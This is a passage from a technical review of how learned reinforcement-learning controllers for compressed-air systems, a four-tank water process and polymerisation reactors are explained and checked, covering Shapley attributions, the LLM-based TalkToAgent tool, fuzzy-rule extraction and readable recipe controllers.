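For the real policy, Bezold and colleagues replaced the single baseline with 1,024 random background states and explained the policy's output in 120 other states. Pressure had the largest average influence in every version under both methods. The table shows the other scores relative to a pressure score of 1.00, along with the compressor level that had the highest Shapley score in each version.

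| Version | First forecast, gradient | First forecast, Shapley | Compressor level, gradient | Compressor level, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compressor, one-step forecast | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Three compressors, one step | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Three compressors, three steps | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Three compressors, five steps | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The two methods disagree most clearly in the version with a three-step forecast. The level of compressor 1 ranked second by Shapley value, after pressure and just ahead of the first forecast, but sixth out of seven inputs by gradient. This may be because the policy reacts to this input in steps. The gradient would then usually be zero, while the Shapley calculation, which compares states that are far apart, would include the jumps between steps. A sweep of that one input would show whether this is the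 reason.

The paper concludes that compressor levels play a secondary role. This conclusion fits the first row of the table well but the last row rather poorly, because in the last row one compressor level had more influence than every forecast value except the first.

Averages of this kind don't show whether an input raised or lowered the output, but the researchers also plotted individual Shapley values for the version with three compressors and a one-step forecast. The effects had the signs that physics requires: low pressure raised the output, high pressure lowered it, and a higher demand forecast raised it. Both pressure effects were nearly linear.

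One pattern that was harder to explain was that the fixed-speed compressor's level tended to lower the total output when the compressor was off. Bezold and colleagues suggest that at low demand even this compressor's minimum output would be too much, though they advise caution about this reading. The pattern would fit equally well if the policy had learned to leave the compressor off because starting it uses up the allowance. Both explanations sound sensible to an engineer, and the plot doesn't show which is right.

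They then explained nine single decisions, one for each combination of minimum, normal or maximum pressure with forecast demand of 0, 50 or 100%. Minimum pressure raised the output and maximum pressure lowered it, while a 0% forecast lowered it and a 100% forecast raised it. The most informative case is probably maximum pressure with full demand, where the two inputs have opposite effects. An operator would want to know which effect is stronger, and for how long. At minimum pressure with full demand, the compressors may already be at full output, and the attributions could then shrink as they did in the made-up example.

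Finally, the researchers plotted Shapley values over time, once with demand varying at constant pressure and once with pressure varying at constant demand. The forecast's contribution rose and fell with demand, as expected. Pressure's contribution stayed positive as pressure varied, even though the earlier plots show high pressure lowering the output. Both results can be correct if the simulated pressure stayed below the average of the background states. Readers need to check whether it did before drawing any conclusion from the sign.

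These sequences also hold the pressure constant, whereas in a real plant it falls if demand rises and the compressors lag behind. An engineer who wants to explain an actual disturbance needs a run in which the controller's actions change the pressure.

### Impossible states and cancelled outputs

Demand five seconds from now is usually close to demand ten seconds from now. If the five forecast values in each random state are drawn independently, many states will have demand jumping between 10% and 90% of its maximum several times in 25 seconds. The policy still gives an output for these states, but nobody needs to know what it would do in them.

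Even with realistic background states, the usual Shapley software can create impossible combinations, because it replaces unknown inputs with values from other states. For example, it can combine the present demand with compressor levels from a much busier hour. Beechey and colleagues mainly avoid this by filling in unknown inputs only from states that agree with the known ones, but their method can give credit to an input that the policy never uses.

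For example, suppose a policy calculates 0.6 × d₁, where d₁ is the first forecast, and the second forecast, d₂, always equals d₁. When forecast demand rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the output rises by 0.24. The usual software attributes all of this to d₁. The other calculation attributes 0.12 to each forecast, because knowing either one is enough to determine the output. An engineer who wants to know which failed signal would upset the controller needs the first answer, since losing d₂ would have no effect. The second answer is better for finding out what information about the factory the decision reflects. A report on a controller should state which calculation produced its numbers.

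The cooling-plant study by Stobert and colleagues took its background states from a simulated year of operation, which is closer to what the controller would meet. It also showed how misleading a single input can be when temperatures are connected. A high return temperature in the process cooling circuit made the policy less likely to start a chiller, because when the gap between that temperature and the one on the other side of a heat exchanger is large, the exchanger can remove the heat without the chiller. An engineer who applied the sign check to each temperature separately might have thought the sign was wrong and rejected a sensible policy.

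Bezold and colleagues also added up the attributions for all three compressors:

φⱼ(total) = φⱼ(compressor 1) + φⱼ(compressor 2) + φⱼ(compressor 3)

This loses information whenever an input shifts load from one compressor to another. If the current level of compressor 1 raises its own next setpoint by 0.30 and lowers compressor 2's by 0.30, the total is zero, and the input appears to have no influence even though it determines which compressor runs.

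This could explain much of the paper's finding that compressor levels matter little. Pressure and demand determine how much air the factory needs, while the state of the compressors should mostly affect how the controller divides that total among them. One compressor at 80% and two at 40% may deliver the same amount of air but use different amounts of electricity, and the two arrangements wear the machines differently. Stobert and colleagues calculated attributions separately for each of their controller's 13 outputs. That would have been easy here, with only three compressors.

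### Explaining an action is different from explaining its result

All three tests explain the policy's actions. Beechey and colleagues call these its behaviour, and distinguish them from outcomes, such as the return the policy earns, and from predictions, which are estimates of those outcomes. In their example, a road sign makes a self-driving car turn right at a junction where the left and right routes take equally long. The sign therefore contributes to the car's behaviour but not to the outcome.

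An input can determine which of two similar variable-speed compressors starts without affecting the electricity bill. The finding that pressure dominates the policy's output therefore does not show that the policy's use of pressure produced the 4% saving.

Beechey and colleagues explain an outcome by calculating what would happen if the policy lacked an input whenever it reached a particular state but had full information in all others. For the compressors, an engineer could hide the demand forecast in one situation, let the simulation continue and compare the energy used and the lowest pressure reached. Explaining a prediction means finding which inputs raise or lower an estimate of future reward. An input can be useful for that estimate even if it doesn't affect the policy's choice of action.

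They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or the policy's internal reasoning, and that people tend to build stories around them. In a 2023 paper of their own, they accidentally swapped the contributions of two inputs, and their discussion of the swapped numbers still seemed reasonable enough to publish. Attributions for an industrial controller would be at least as easy to misread, because there are dozens of inputs and the reader expects the attributions to make sense.

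Bezold and colleagues may have done something similar when they took lower output at high pressure as a sign that the policy had learned that compressing air to a higher pressure takes more energy. The reward penalises overpressure directly, so the policy would have reduced its output at high pressure even if compression took the same energy at any pressure. Retraining the policy without the pressure penalty would show how much of the response comes from the extra energy needed.

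### Plausible behaviour, unfinished tests

There is good evidence that the controller behaves plausibly. Output rises with demand and falls with pressure, and more compressors switch on as demand grows. The main gaps are the missing sweeps at low pressure and the unexplained behaviour of the fixed-speed compressor. These plausibility checks take little effort, and a controller that failed them would not be worth testing further.

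Faithfulness is less certain. The researchers did one useful test of it, though they presented it differently. When they calculated attributions for a policy trained for only five rounds, the most important input was a compressor level, with pressure and forecast far behind. They conclude that attributions are meaningful only once a policy has learned plausible control, but the odd profile was probably a correct description of a bad policy. It shows that the attributions depend on what the network has learned and do not simply reflect the importance of pressure in any compressed-air system.

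A stronger test is to remove the inputs that appear unimportant in an explanation. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution*, did this with a learned controller for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Attributions and extracted rules helped cut the number of sensors by more than 70%, and the reduced controller still acted much like the original. Engineers could similarly freeze the compressor-level inputs at typical values and replay the full two weeks. If the energy use, starts and pressures barely changed, the levels would indeed be secondary.

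The paper makes stronger safety claims than its tests can support. It describes the policy as "operationally safe" and suitable for real-world deployment, although its introduction says that rare and adversarial situations need further research. A large negative attribution at high pressure shows that the policy acts to reduce the pressure, but not that the pressure stays within its limit.

If demand stops suddenly while all three compressors are delivering a combined 0.14 m³/s of free air into 5 m³ of storage, the pressure rises by roughly 0.028 bar per second. Starting from 7.9 bar, the tank passes 8 bar in under four seconds, possibly before the policy's next decision. Whether this matters depends on how far below the limit the controller normally runs and how quickly the lower-level controls unload the compressors. Engineers would have to simulate the event, and the tank would still need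 a relief valve that works without the controller.

The attributions can help choose which faults to simulate. Pressure has the most influence in every version of the policy, so a pressure transmitter stuck at a low reading should be one of the first. The policy would keep supplying air while the real pressure climbed, and the explanation for each decision would seem sensible because it would be based on the incorrect reading.

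## The four-tank process: answering an engineer's questions

When a compressor speeds up, the tank pressure starts to rise at once, so an engineer can judge the action from the next reading. Other processes, like the boiling steam drum, may move the wrong way at first, so a correct action looks like a mistake. An attribution doesn't help much with this, because it shows what the controller reacted to, not what should happen next.

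TalkToAgent, published in September 2025, lets an engineer type questions about a learned controller. For each question, a language model chooses an attribution, a forecast or a counterfactual, then describes the result in words. Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulated set of four water tanks, where levels often move the wrong way at first.

### Two pumps and four levels

The quadruple-tank process is a teaching rig that dates from 1996 at the Lund Institute of Technology in Sweden (Johansson, Horch and colleagues, 1999, *Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process*). Upper tank 3 drains into lower tank 1, and upper tank 4 drains into lower tank 2. Pump 1 feeds tanks 1 and 4, and pump 2 feeds tanks 2 and 3. The controller sets the two pump voltages to hold the levels in tanks 1 and 2 at their setpoints.

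Valves determine how each pump's water divides. In *PC-Gym* (2024), the library of simulated processes that Kim and colleagues used, 20% goes directly to the lower tank and 80% goes to the upper tank on the other side. Pump 1 is therefore the main supply for tank 2, and pump 2 for tank 1. Shu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Numbers Beat Words*, measured the steady effect of each pump on the PC-Gym tanks:

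| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 up by 1 V | +5 mm | +29 mm |
| Pump 2 up by 1 V | +24 mm | +8 mm |

One of these effects can change sign. An extra volt on pump 1 raises level 1 by 5 mm if pump 2's voltage stays constant. But if another control loop uses pump 2 to hold level 2 steady, that loop lowers pump 2's voltage by about 3.6 V, and level 1 ends up about 82 mm lower. An engineer who checks the sign of a response on this rig has to know what the other pump is doing.

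Timing causes more trouble, because a correct move can first send a level the wrong way, which is called an inverse response. Suppose both pumps run at 5 V, and level 1 has to fall while level 2 rises. The correct move is to speed up pump 1 and slow down pump 2, say by 1 V each. Pump 1 immediately puts an extra 0.17 litres per second into tank 1, while tank 3 keeps draining into tank 1 at almost the old rate. By PC-Gym's equations, level 1 rises by about 1.4 mm in the first 20 seconds, returns to its starting point after a little over 40 seconds and eventually settles 21 mm below it. Level 2 also moves the wrong way first, dipping before it rises.

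The learned controller makes a decision every 20 seconds, so in this example it takes its next reading when level 1 looks worst. An operator who judged the move at that point would undo it, and a controller tuned to react quickly might do the same. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026), written for fusion experiments, warns that inverse response can destabilise an overly aggressive controller, because the error grows at first even though it would eventually have shrunk.

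The rig is also slow with the valves in this position. Johansson and colleagues found that when less than half of the total flow goes directly to the lower tanks, good control is almost ten times slower than in the easy setting. Some of their students mistook the slow response for a fault and stopped valid experiments to look for the cause. The teachers learned to give students a simple forecast beforehand of how long each response would take.

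### From a typed question to a calculation

TalkToAgent gives a language model five roles, each with its own instructions. The coordinator reads the question and chooses a tool and details such as the time and the pump. The explainer receives the tool's plots and writes a short answer. For questions that need new code, the coder writes it and the evaluator checks that it does what the user asked. If the code fails, the debugger works out why and sends advice to the coder. The tools are ordinary programs, so the numbers in the plots come from them rather than from the language model.

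One published question is which variable contributed most to the controller's decisions at 4,020 seconds. The tool answers it by calculating Shapley values, the same kind of attribution used for the compressors. The error in level 2 has the largest effect on pump 1, at +5.8, and the error in level 1 has the largest effect on pump 2, at −1.35. This pairing is right, because the gains that Shu and colleagues measured show that pump 1 mainly moves level 2. Someone looking at the pipes would expect the pairing to be reversed.

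The answer is still hard to use. The 5.8 has no unit, though it is probably in volts because the pumps run from 0.1 to 10 V. The policy also receives both the level and the error for each lower tank. These change together when the level moves, so some of the credit for a change in level 2 may be assigned to that tank's error instead. Kim and colleagues also corrected an error in their Shapley software after making a figure for the main paper, so the two published sets of numbers differ slightly. They report that their conclusions did not change, but the language model had explained the uncorrected numbers just as confidently.

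### Splitting the expected reward

For a question about what the controller is trying to achieve, TalkToAgent splits up Q, the expected total of future rewards after an action:

Q(s, a) = expected value of Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ × rₜ,ₖ

Here k indexes the objectives, t indexes the steps and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9. The controller's reward had three parts, one for each objective. They penalised the squared error in level 1, the squared error in level 2 and, much more weakly, the size of each pump movement. The coder rewrites the reward program to return the three parts separately, and a simulator runs the policy forward to show when the controller receives each part.

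The made-up numbers below show what the split adds. The last row and last column include the discount.

| Time after action | Level 1 | Level 2 | Pump movement | All, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| 20 s | −1.4 | −3.8 | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| 40 s | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 60 s | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Sum, discounted | −3.3 | −9.6 | −0.6 | −13.5 |

The level 1 column shows a penalty that grows for 20 seconds and then shrinks, which is the inverse response. An engineer could not see this from the total of −13.5. An operator who had seen the column beforehand would have less reason to intervene when the level rose. The discount factor also suits this delay, because a reward 40 seconds away still has 81% of the weight of an immediate one.

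The split alone does not show what the policy was aiming for, though. In the published answer for 4,000 seconds, the action is "primarily aimed at reducing the large tracking error" in level 2, because level 2's penalty dominates just after the action. But a large penalty shows only that level 2 was far from its setpoint, and it would have been just as large if the policy had ignored level 2. To support a claim about the policy's aim, the engineer would need the same split for a different action, to see which penalties the chosen action reduced.

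The forecast also depends on a simulator. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real plant may not have one, but chose this approach because it works without retraining the controller. Where a simulator exists, its errors carry over into the explanation. On the Darmstadt heating network, for example, a forecast from the simulator would have reassured an operator when the real water was too cold.

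### "More conservative" as a formula

Counterfactuals in earlier research mostly replaced a single action at a single moment. Engineers are more likely to ask why the controller wasn't gentler. TalkToAgent turns such words into a number, α, and applies this rule to the recorded pump voltages:

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

Suppose the original controller stepped a pump from 2 to 4 V and held it there. With α = 0.3, the first new voltage is 2 + 0.3 × (4 − 2) = 2.6 V, and the second is 2.6 + 0.3 × (4 − 2.6) = 3.02 V. After ten steps, or 200 seconds, the voltage reaches 3.94 V, a rise gradual enough to reasonably count as "conservative".

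For "aggressive", α is greater than 1, which makes the voltage overshoot its target. With α = 1.5, the same step gives 5, 3.5 and 4.25 V, swinging around 4 V before it settles. At α = 2, the pump alternates between 6 and 2 V indefinitely. If the simulated levels then oscillate, an engineer might conclude that aggressive control doesn't suit the tanks, when the formula caused the oscillation. As written, the rule also smooths voltages that the policy computed for the original levels. A more conservative controller would have responded to the new levels as they drifted from the original ones.

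Users can also ask for a completely different policy, which the coder writes. One published example replaces the learned controller with an on-off rule between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds. Pump 1 runs at 8 V when the error in lower tank 1 is negative and at 1 V otherwise, and pump 2 follows the same rule for lower tank 2. According to the answer, level 1 then drops sharply, level 2 overshoots, and the learned policy is better.

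That outcome appears to make sense only if a negative error means that the level is too high. The rule then runs pump 1 hard when tank 1 is too full, and if both lower tanks are too low, it slows both pumps to 1 V and lets the tanks drain. Nobody would install such a controller, so outperforming it is not evidence of good control, and the answer doesn't include a warning about this. A plant would mostly want to compare a learned controller with its existing PID loops or MPC, but TalkToAgent instructs its coder to refuse both.

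### A cure for one level that harms the other

One counterfactual concerns the inverse response. The published results suggest that at 4,000 seconds level 1 had to fall and level 2 had to rise. The policy sped up pump 1 and slowed pump 2, and level 1 first rose. The user asked why the controller didn't take the opposite action for 200 seconds to prevent this rise.

To produce the opposite behaviour, the software reverses each movement around the starting voltage, so a pump that went from 5 to 7 V might go to 3 V instead. Slowing pump 1 cuts the direct flow into tank 1, and level 1 starts to fall immediately, as the user wanted. But pump 1 also supplies most of tank 2's water, through tank 4, so level 2 soon drops when it should be rising. The extra water from pump 2 fills tank 3, which drains into tank 1. With the 1 V moves from the earlier example, the improvement in level 1 would last about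 40 seconds. The level would then rise, and after 200 seconds it would be about 17 mm above its starting point.

Kim and colleagues similarly report that the opposite action immediately relieved the inverse response in level 1 but worsened the one in level 2 and degraded control overall. Strictly speaking, level 2's movement is worse than an inverse response, which would correct itself without a change of action.

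The paper's supplementary material prints the language model's full answer to the question, which is different. In that version, the opposite action "worsens both instant and long-term control" and amplifies the inverse response. The claim about instant control seems wrong for level 1, whose instant response was what the user had asked about. The opposite action would relieve level 1 for only two or three points on a plot with readings every 20 seconds, so the relief is easy to miss beside the large error that follows. An engineer who read only the text would learn, correctly, that the opposite action was a bad idea, but not that moving both levels to their setpoints requires accepting the inverse response.

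### What the tests measured

Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions, 20 for each of four tools and 10 for a fifth that writes new policies, and ran the full set ten times. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, sent 97.5% of the questions to the right tool, which is about two mistakes per run. Without examples, it sent 96.6% to the right tool. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. GPT-4.1 also extracted all times, voltages and α values correctly.

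The ten repetitions show that the routing is consistent, but they add no new questions. Each of the 90 questions also matched one of the five tools, so the reported test doesn't show whether the coordinator returns an error, as instructed, when no tool applies. An operator might ask, for example, whether a level transmitter has failed, which none of the tools can determine.

To test how well the system wrote new policies, the researchers made ten requests in each of seven trials and allowed up to ten attempts per request. They tried GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, each with and without the debugger. The debugger clearly reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same mistake, typically using lists of the wrong length. The evaluator also caught policies that ran but did not do what was requested, such as one that failed to keep pump 1 at its maximum whenever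 level 1 was below 0.2 m.

The evaluator is itself a language model, so code that it wrongly approves could count as a success. For rules this simple, a few lines of ordinary code could search the simulated run for moments when level 1 was below 0.2 m and pump 1 was not at its maximum. That check would be stronger and take almost no extra work.

These results show that GPT-4.1 can usually find the right tool and produce working code. Neither test scored the explanations, which the researchers judged qualitatively from a handful of examples, and no operators took part. In the answer about opposite control, the text was wrong even though the routing and simulation were correct.

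### Knowing the tanks and knowing the policy

Kim and colleagues call their explanations domain-aware. The published answers name tanks and pumps and often give the expected effect on the levels, but they mostly leave out units, and none names an operating constraint.

The pumps' voltage limit could easily matter here. With both pumps at their 10 V maximum, PC-Gym's published parameters give a steady level of 0.36 m in tank 1 and 0.43 m in tank 2. Setpoints in training ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 m, so if Kim and colleagues kept those parameters, the controller sometimes had targets it could not hold. The useful answer to "Why is level 1 stuck at 0.36 m?" would then be "Both pumps are at 10 V, and the target of 0.5 m is out of reach." An attribution would point to the large error in level 1, which the engineer can already see. The question is realistic, since the best learned controller in *PC-Gym*'s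 tests held level 1 noticeably off its target.

The explainer gets its knowledge of the plant from the prompt, which describes the tanks and instructs it to relate every result to how the pumps affect the levels. This is sensible and probably prevents many silly answers, but it also means that the language model could write a correct account of the tanks regardless of what the policy was doing. The warmer-feed explanation for the heated tank had the same weakness.

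Shu and colleagues used language models to tune ordinary controllers on these tanks and found that a prompt can be misleading. Given data on how each pump affects each level, a model proposed the same unusual, lopsided tuning in all ten runs and seemed to be reasoning about the coupling. The researchers then noticed that the prompt's example of the answer format was lopsided in the same direction. When they used a neutral example, the model still beat simple tuning methods but no longer reliably reached that tuning. An explanation that mentions the coupling between tanks may likewise repeat the plant description and draw little from the policy.

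Readers can't be relied on to notice invented facts in an explanation. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants showed no significant preference for explanations without them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) suggests a better test, though for language models that explain their own answers. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. For the tanks, an engineer or another language model could predict pump 1's voltage if the target for level 2 were 5 cm higher, once with the explanation and once without it. Running the policy gives the correct answer in milliseconds, so researchers could score hundreds of cases. An explanation that only described the tanks well should improve predictions less than one that described the policy, particularly if some of the test policies had deliberate faults.

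### Extracting rules before writing sentences

Another way to keep a language model's explanations close to the policy is to restrict the information it receives. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first train a decision tree to imitate the policy, then give the language model only the branch that led to each decision. In one set of ambiguous situations from a simulated search-and-rescue task, these explanations identified the policy's strategy in 18 of 20 cases, while explanations based on raw examples of the policy's behaviour identified it in none. For long-term goals in another version of the task, however, the raw examples did slightly better.

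*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) applies a similar idea to controllers. The framework samples the controller's actions and fits fuzzy rules to them. A fuzzy rule can apply partly. Suppose one rule sets pump 1 to 8 V if level 2 is low, and another sets it to 4 V if level 2 is near its target. A level that counts as 70% low and 30% near its target gives 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 V. In the real framework, each rule's output is a small linear formula, which the software reduces to one typical value for the reader. The software also calculates each input's salience, which is its average weight in those formulas. A language model then turns the rules and saliences into a report.

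The rules imitate the controller, so their accuracy matters. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, Yin and colleagues found that rules could match the controller's actions more closely on average and still reproduce the pole's movement less well. Rules fitted only around one starting point had an average error of 5.0 in the force on the cart. After some training on the full range of states, that error rose to 8.2, but the pole's movement under the rules came about seven times closer to its movement under the real controller. The first set of rules had copied the controller well near the start but poorly in the states that followed. An explanation of an inverse response would face the same difficulty, because the tanks pass through several states before a level reverses direction.

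The other test used a small wheeled robot that a reinforcement-learning policy steered around obstacles. Each method received a faithfulness score, which measures how well the stated importance of each input correlates with an estimate of its real effect. Over four maps, the framework averaged 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for Shapley values and 0.45 to 0.52 for LIME. On one map its lead over Shapley values was only 0.02, far less than the variation between locations. The rules reproduced 74 to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, a clear improvement on LIME's 24 to 29%, but did not account for the remaining fifth or more.

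All of these scores are for the rules and saliences. Yin and colleagues did not score the sentences the language model wrote, and their "simulated user experiments" are worked scenarios with an imaginary engineer. Their one large test of language models again measured routing. Five small models chose the scope of the explanation for 1,000 requests and were right 94.5 to 100% of the time.

The rules make it possible to check the words. The table shows how strongly the nine rules turn the robot during one phase of its journey, as it passes an obstacle. A low angle means the object is nearly straight ahead.

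| | Obstacle angle low | Obstacle angle medium | Obstacle angle high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target angle low | 0.340 | 0.360 | 0.290 |
| Target angle medium | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| Target angle high | 0.246 | 0.195 | 0.217 |

Yin and colleagues write that lower obstacle angles "consistently lead to larger turning strengths", but this is true only of the middle row. They also conclude that information about obstacles dominates in this phase, yet the salience is 0.074 for the obstacle's direction and 0.071 for the target's. Their account of a robot that avoids collisions first and looks for its target later is somewhat neater than the rules. Readers can check this quickly because the paper prints the rules beside the account. TalkToAgent's plots allow a similar check, but readers have to judge curves by eye.

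Nobody appears to have tried the framework on a process plant, and it would be hard to apply even to the four tanks. The cart's controller has two inputs, so three fuzzy categories for each give nine rules. The tank policy has six inputs, which would give 729. For the robot, Yin and colleagues kept only the two or three most influential inputs in each phase. With three inputs and two categories each, the tanks would need eight rules, and an engineer could read them all. But the two lower levels and their errors make four inputs, so the rules would have to omit at least one of those, as well as both upper levels, which show how much water is still on its way down.

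## Polymerisation reactors: controllers an engineer can read

Rules that imitate a neural policy can mislead an engineer where their outputs differ from the policy's. This problem disappears if the readable rules control the plant directly. Reinforcement learning can produce a controller that is a recipe, a formula or a set of PID gains, and such a controller might need no post-hoc explanation. Several groups have tried this on chemical reactors, where a wrong control action can be dangerous, but so far only in simulation.

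### Heat that makes more heat

Polymerisation joins small molecules (monomers) into long chains, and the reaction gives off heat. A cooling jacket around the reactor carries the heat away. The two rates are roughly:

heat released = ΔH × V × k × C × exp(−E / RT)

heat removed = U × A × (T − Tc)

T is the reactor temperature in kelvin, Tc the coolant temperature, C the reactant concentration and V the volume. ΔH is the heat released per mole reacted, k and E describe how fast the reaction goes, R is the gas constant, and U × A measures how easily heat passes through the wall. Heat removal rises linearly with temperature, while heat release rises exponentially until the reactants run low. Above some temperature, each extra degree increases heat release more than heat removal, and the reactor keeps getting hotter, which engineers call thermal runaway.

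Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, simulate a reactor modelled on an industrial incident. In this reactor, a second, unwanted reaction becomes significant at 480 K. With their figures, warming the reactor from 480 to 490 K makes that reaction about 60 times as fast. The coolant is at 373 K, so the same 10 K rise increases heat removal by only 9%.

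Running too cold can be dangerous as well. In a semi-batch reactor, the plant feeds in monomer gradually so that it reacts as it arrives. If the reactor is too cold, the reaction slows and unreacted monomer builds up. Suppose a reactor at 90 °C holds 10,000 kg, including 800 kg of unreacted monomer that would release 1,000 kJ per kg, and each kg of the contents takes 4 kJ to warm by 1 K. If the cooling failed, the contents could reach 110 °C, which is called the adiabatic temperature. This temperature can be the active constraint even while the reactor is at 90 °C. An operator who asks why the feed has slowed down would then need to be told about the 110 °C, because no instrument shows it.

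Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to process safety. *Integration of resilience engineering and reinforcement learning in chemical process safety* (2024) combines reinforcement learning with resilience engineering, the study of how systems absorb upsets and recover from them.

### Fourteen settings for one batch

Batch plants usually follow an operating recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "feed until the level reaches 2 m, then hold at 90 °C". Simple PID loops hold the setpoints. Experts write the recipe and choose its numbers mostly from experience. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Dean Brandner and Sergio Lucia of TU Dortmund keep the recipe and use reinforcement learning to choose the numbers.

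Their simulated polymerisation reactor has a monomer feed, a cooling jacket and an external heat exchanger. The recipe has three phases:

| Phase | What the plant does | Numbers the learned controller sets | When the phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Increases the feed steadily | Slope of the feed increase, temperature setpoint, two PID gains, final mass | The total mass reaches the chosen value |
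| 2 | Increases the feed at a new rate | Slope, temperature setpoint, two PID gains, maximum feed, time limit | The feed passes its maximum or the time runs out |
| 3 | Closes the feed and lets the remaining monomer react | Temperature setpoint, two PID gains | 99% of the monomer has reacted |

Training cannot change the order of the steps or the structure of the control loops. An outer loop compares the reactor temperature with its setpoint and sends targets to two faster inner loops, one for the jacket and one for the heat exchanger. The derivative gains are all zero, as in most chemical plants.

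Writing the controller down like this makes it easier to check. In the paper's table, the feed closes in phase 3, but according to the text it continues at a constant rate until the batch ends. Before the first batch, an engineer would have to determine which is correct, because an open feed keeps adding monomer.

A neural network still chooses the 14 numbers. Its inputs are ten physical quantities, the settings chosen so far and the current step of the recipe. It returns one setting at a time, and the next phase starts only when all its settings are in place. The controller can therefore adapt phase 2 to how phase 1 went. The ten quantities include the mass of unreacted monomer and the adiabatic temperature, which a real plant would probably have to estimate.

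The settings for phase 1 might be to raise the feed by 50 kg/h every minute, hold 90 °C and stop at 12 tonnes. An engineer can read this plan before the phase runs, and it is a faithful description because the plant carries out exactly those settings. But the engineer can't tell from the plan why the phase stops at 12 tonnes instead of 10. To find out, the engineer has to vary the network's inputs, as with any neural policy. This takes less work here because there are only 14 outputs per batch to investigate.

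### Penalties and certified ranges

Brandner and Lucia handle constraints in two ways. First, the reward includes a high penalty for each violation and smaller ones for abrupt input changes and temperature errors. Such penalties don't guarantee that the constraints will be met, as the heated tank showed. Second, each setting should stay within a range that experts have certified as safe.

Certifying a separate range for each setting may not be enough. A steep feed increase and a low temperature may each be safe alone but let monomer build up when combined. The experts therefore need to certify combinations of settings. Combining only the highest and lowest values of the 14 settings gives 16,384 recipes, which engineers could run through a fast simulator before commissioning. They couldn't do this for a policy that sets the feed and cooling directly, because it has no short list of settings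 to vary.

### More than an hour faster than the manual recipe

The researchers trained controllers for three goals: the most product, the shortest batch, and both together. The best controller for each goal had nearly stopped improving after 40,000 iterations. If each iteration sets one number, this is about 2,900 batches, or more than two and a half years of production at three batches a day, so training a readable controller still requires a simulator. The researchers say their method needs significantly less data than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they give no comparable figure for ordinary reinforcement learning.

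The final tests used 50 simulated batches with new starting conditions. All three recipe controllers finished more than an hour sooner on average than a manually tuned recipe, and none broke a constraint. Nonlinear MPC, which had an exact model of the reactor, was even faster.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 neural controllers that set the feed and the two cooling-water temperatures directly. Only 58 finished all 50 batches within the five-hour limit for each, and only two of those broke constraints in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The better of the two broke them in 1.54% of states and was slower than the manual recipe.

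This result doesn't show that readable controllers perform better in general. The recipe can't raise the best achievable performance, because a neural controller with the same information could in principle reproduce everything the recipe does, but it makes a good policy much easier to find. The best direct controller passed through roughly 410 recorded states per batch. If it set three inputs at each of them, it had to get about 1,200 numbers right, compared with 14 for the recipe. A better training method might close much of the performance gap.

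Fifty batches without a violation are still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% of batches breaking a constraint, which no plant would accept on a reactor that can run away. The test batches also used the same simulated reactor as the training. A fouled jacket or an impure monomer would be a harder test.

The most useful missing comparison is with a single set of 14 numbers that an optimiser chooses once and the plant uses for every batch. The manual recipe's numbers were only "reasonable", so some of the hour saved may come from better numbers. If a fixed set saved most of the hour, the plant could leave out the neural network, and the engineer would have only 14 constants to explain.

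Brandner and Lucia plan to try the method on real equipment. They have also begun to add human judgement to the training, in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026).

### A policy in one line

Hein, Limmer and Runkler at Siemens had earlier looked for policies short enough to write as a single formula. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they tested the idea on a cart that has to balance a pole. They used genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, scores each on a model learned from recorded data, keeps the best and swaps parts between them. After many rounds it returns the best formula found at each length, so an engineer can choose how much complexity to accept.

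The table gives the average penalty for several kinds of controller, so lower is better. The first column of figures is for the learned model and the second for the benchmark simulation that the model approximates.

| Controller | Readable? | Learned model | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Yes | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Linear controller from control theory | Yes | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Short formulas | Yes | 1.88 | 2.71 |
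| Fuzzy rules | Yes | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Neural network | No | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| New search at every step | No | 1.25 | 4.20 |

Readability cost nothing here. One of the formulas was simply:

force = 6.98 × angle + 2 × angular speed + position + 0.94 × speed

Its penalty on the benchmark was 2.73, slightly better than the neural network's. A nearly upright pole behaves almost linearly, which makes this result less surprising. *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (2024) argues that linear policies are too limited for hard tasks and proposes joining several linear pieces instead.

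The last row of the table shows a controller that searched the learned model for the best sequence of actions at every step. It did far better than the others on the model and much worse on the benchmark, presumably because it exploited the model's errors. The Siemens researchers expect short formulas to be less prone to this. The comparison supports that expectation only weakly, because the neural network's penalty rose by 1.0 between the two columns and the formulas' penalty rose by 0.8.

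### The formula on a polymerisation reactor

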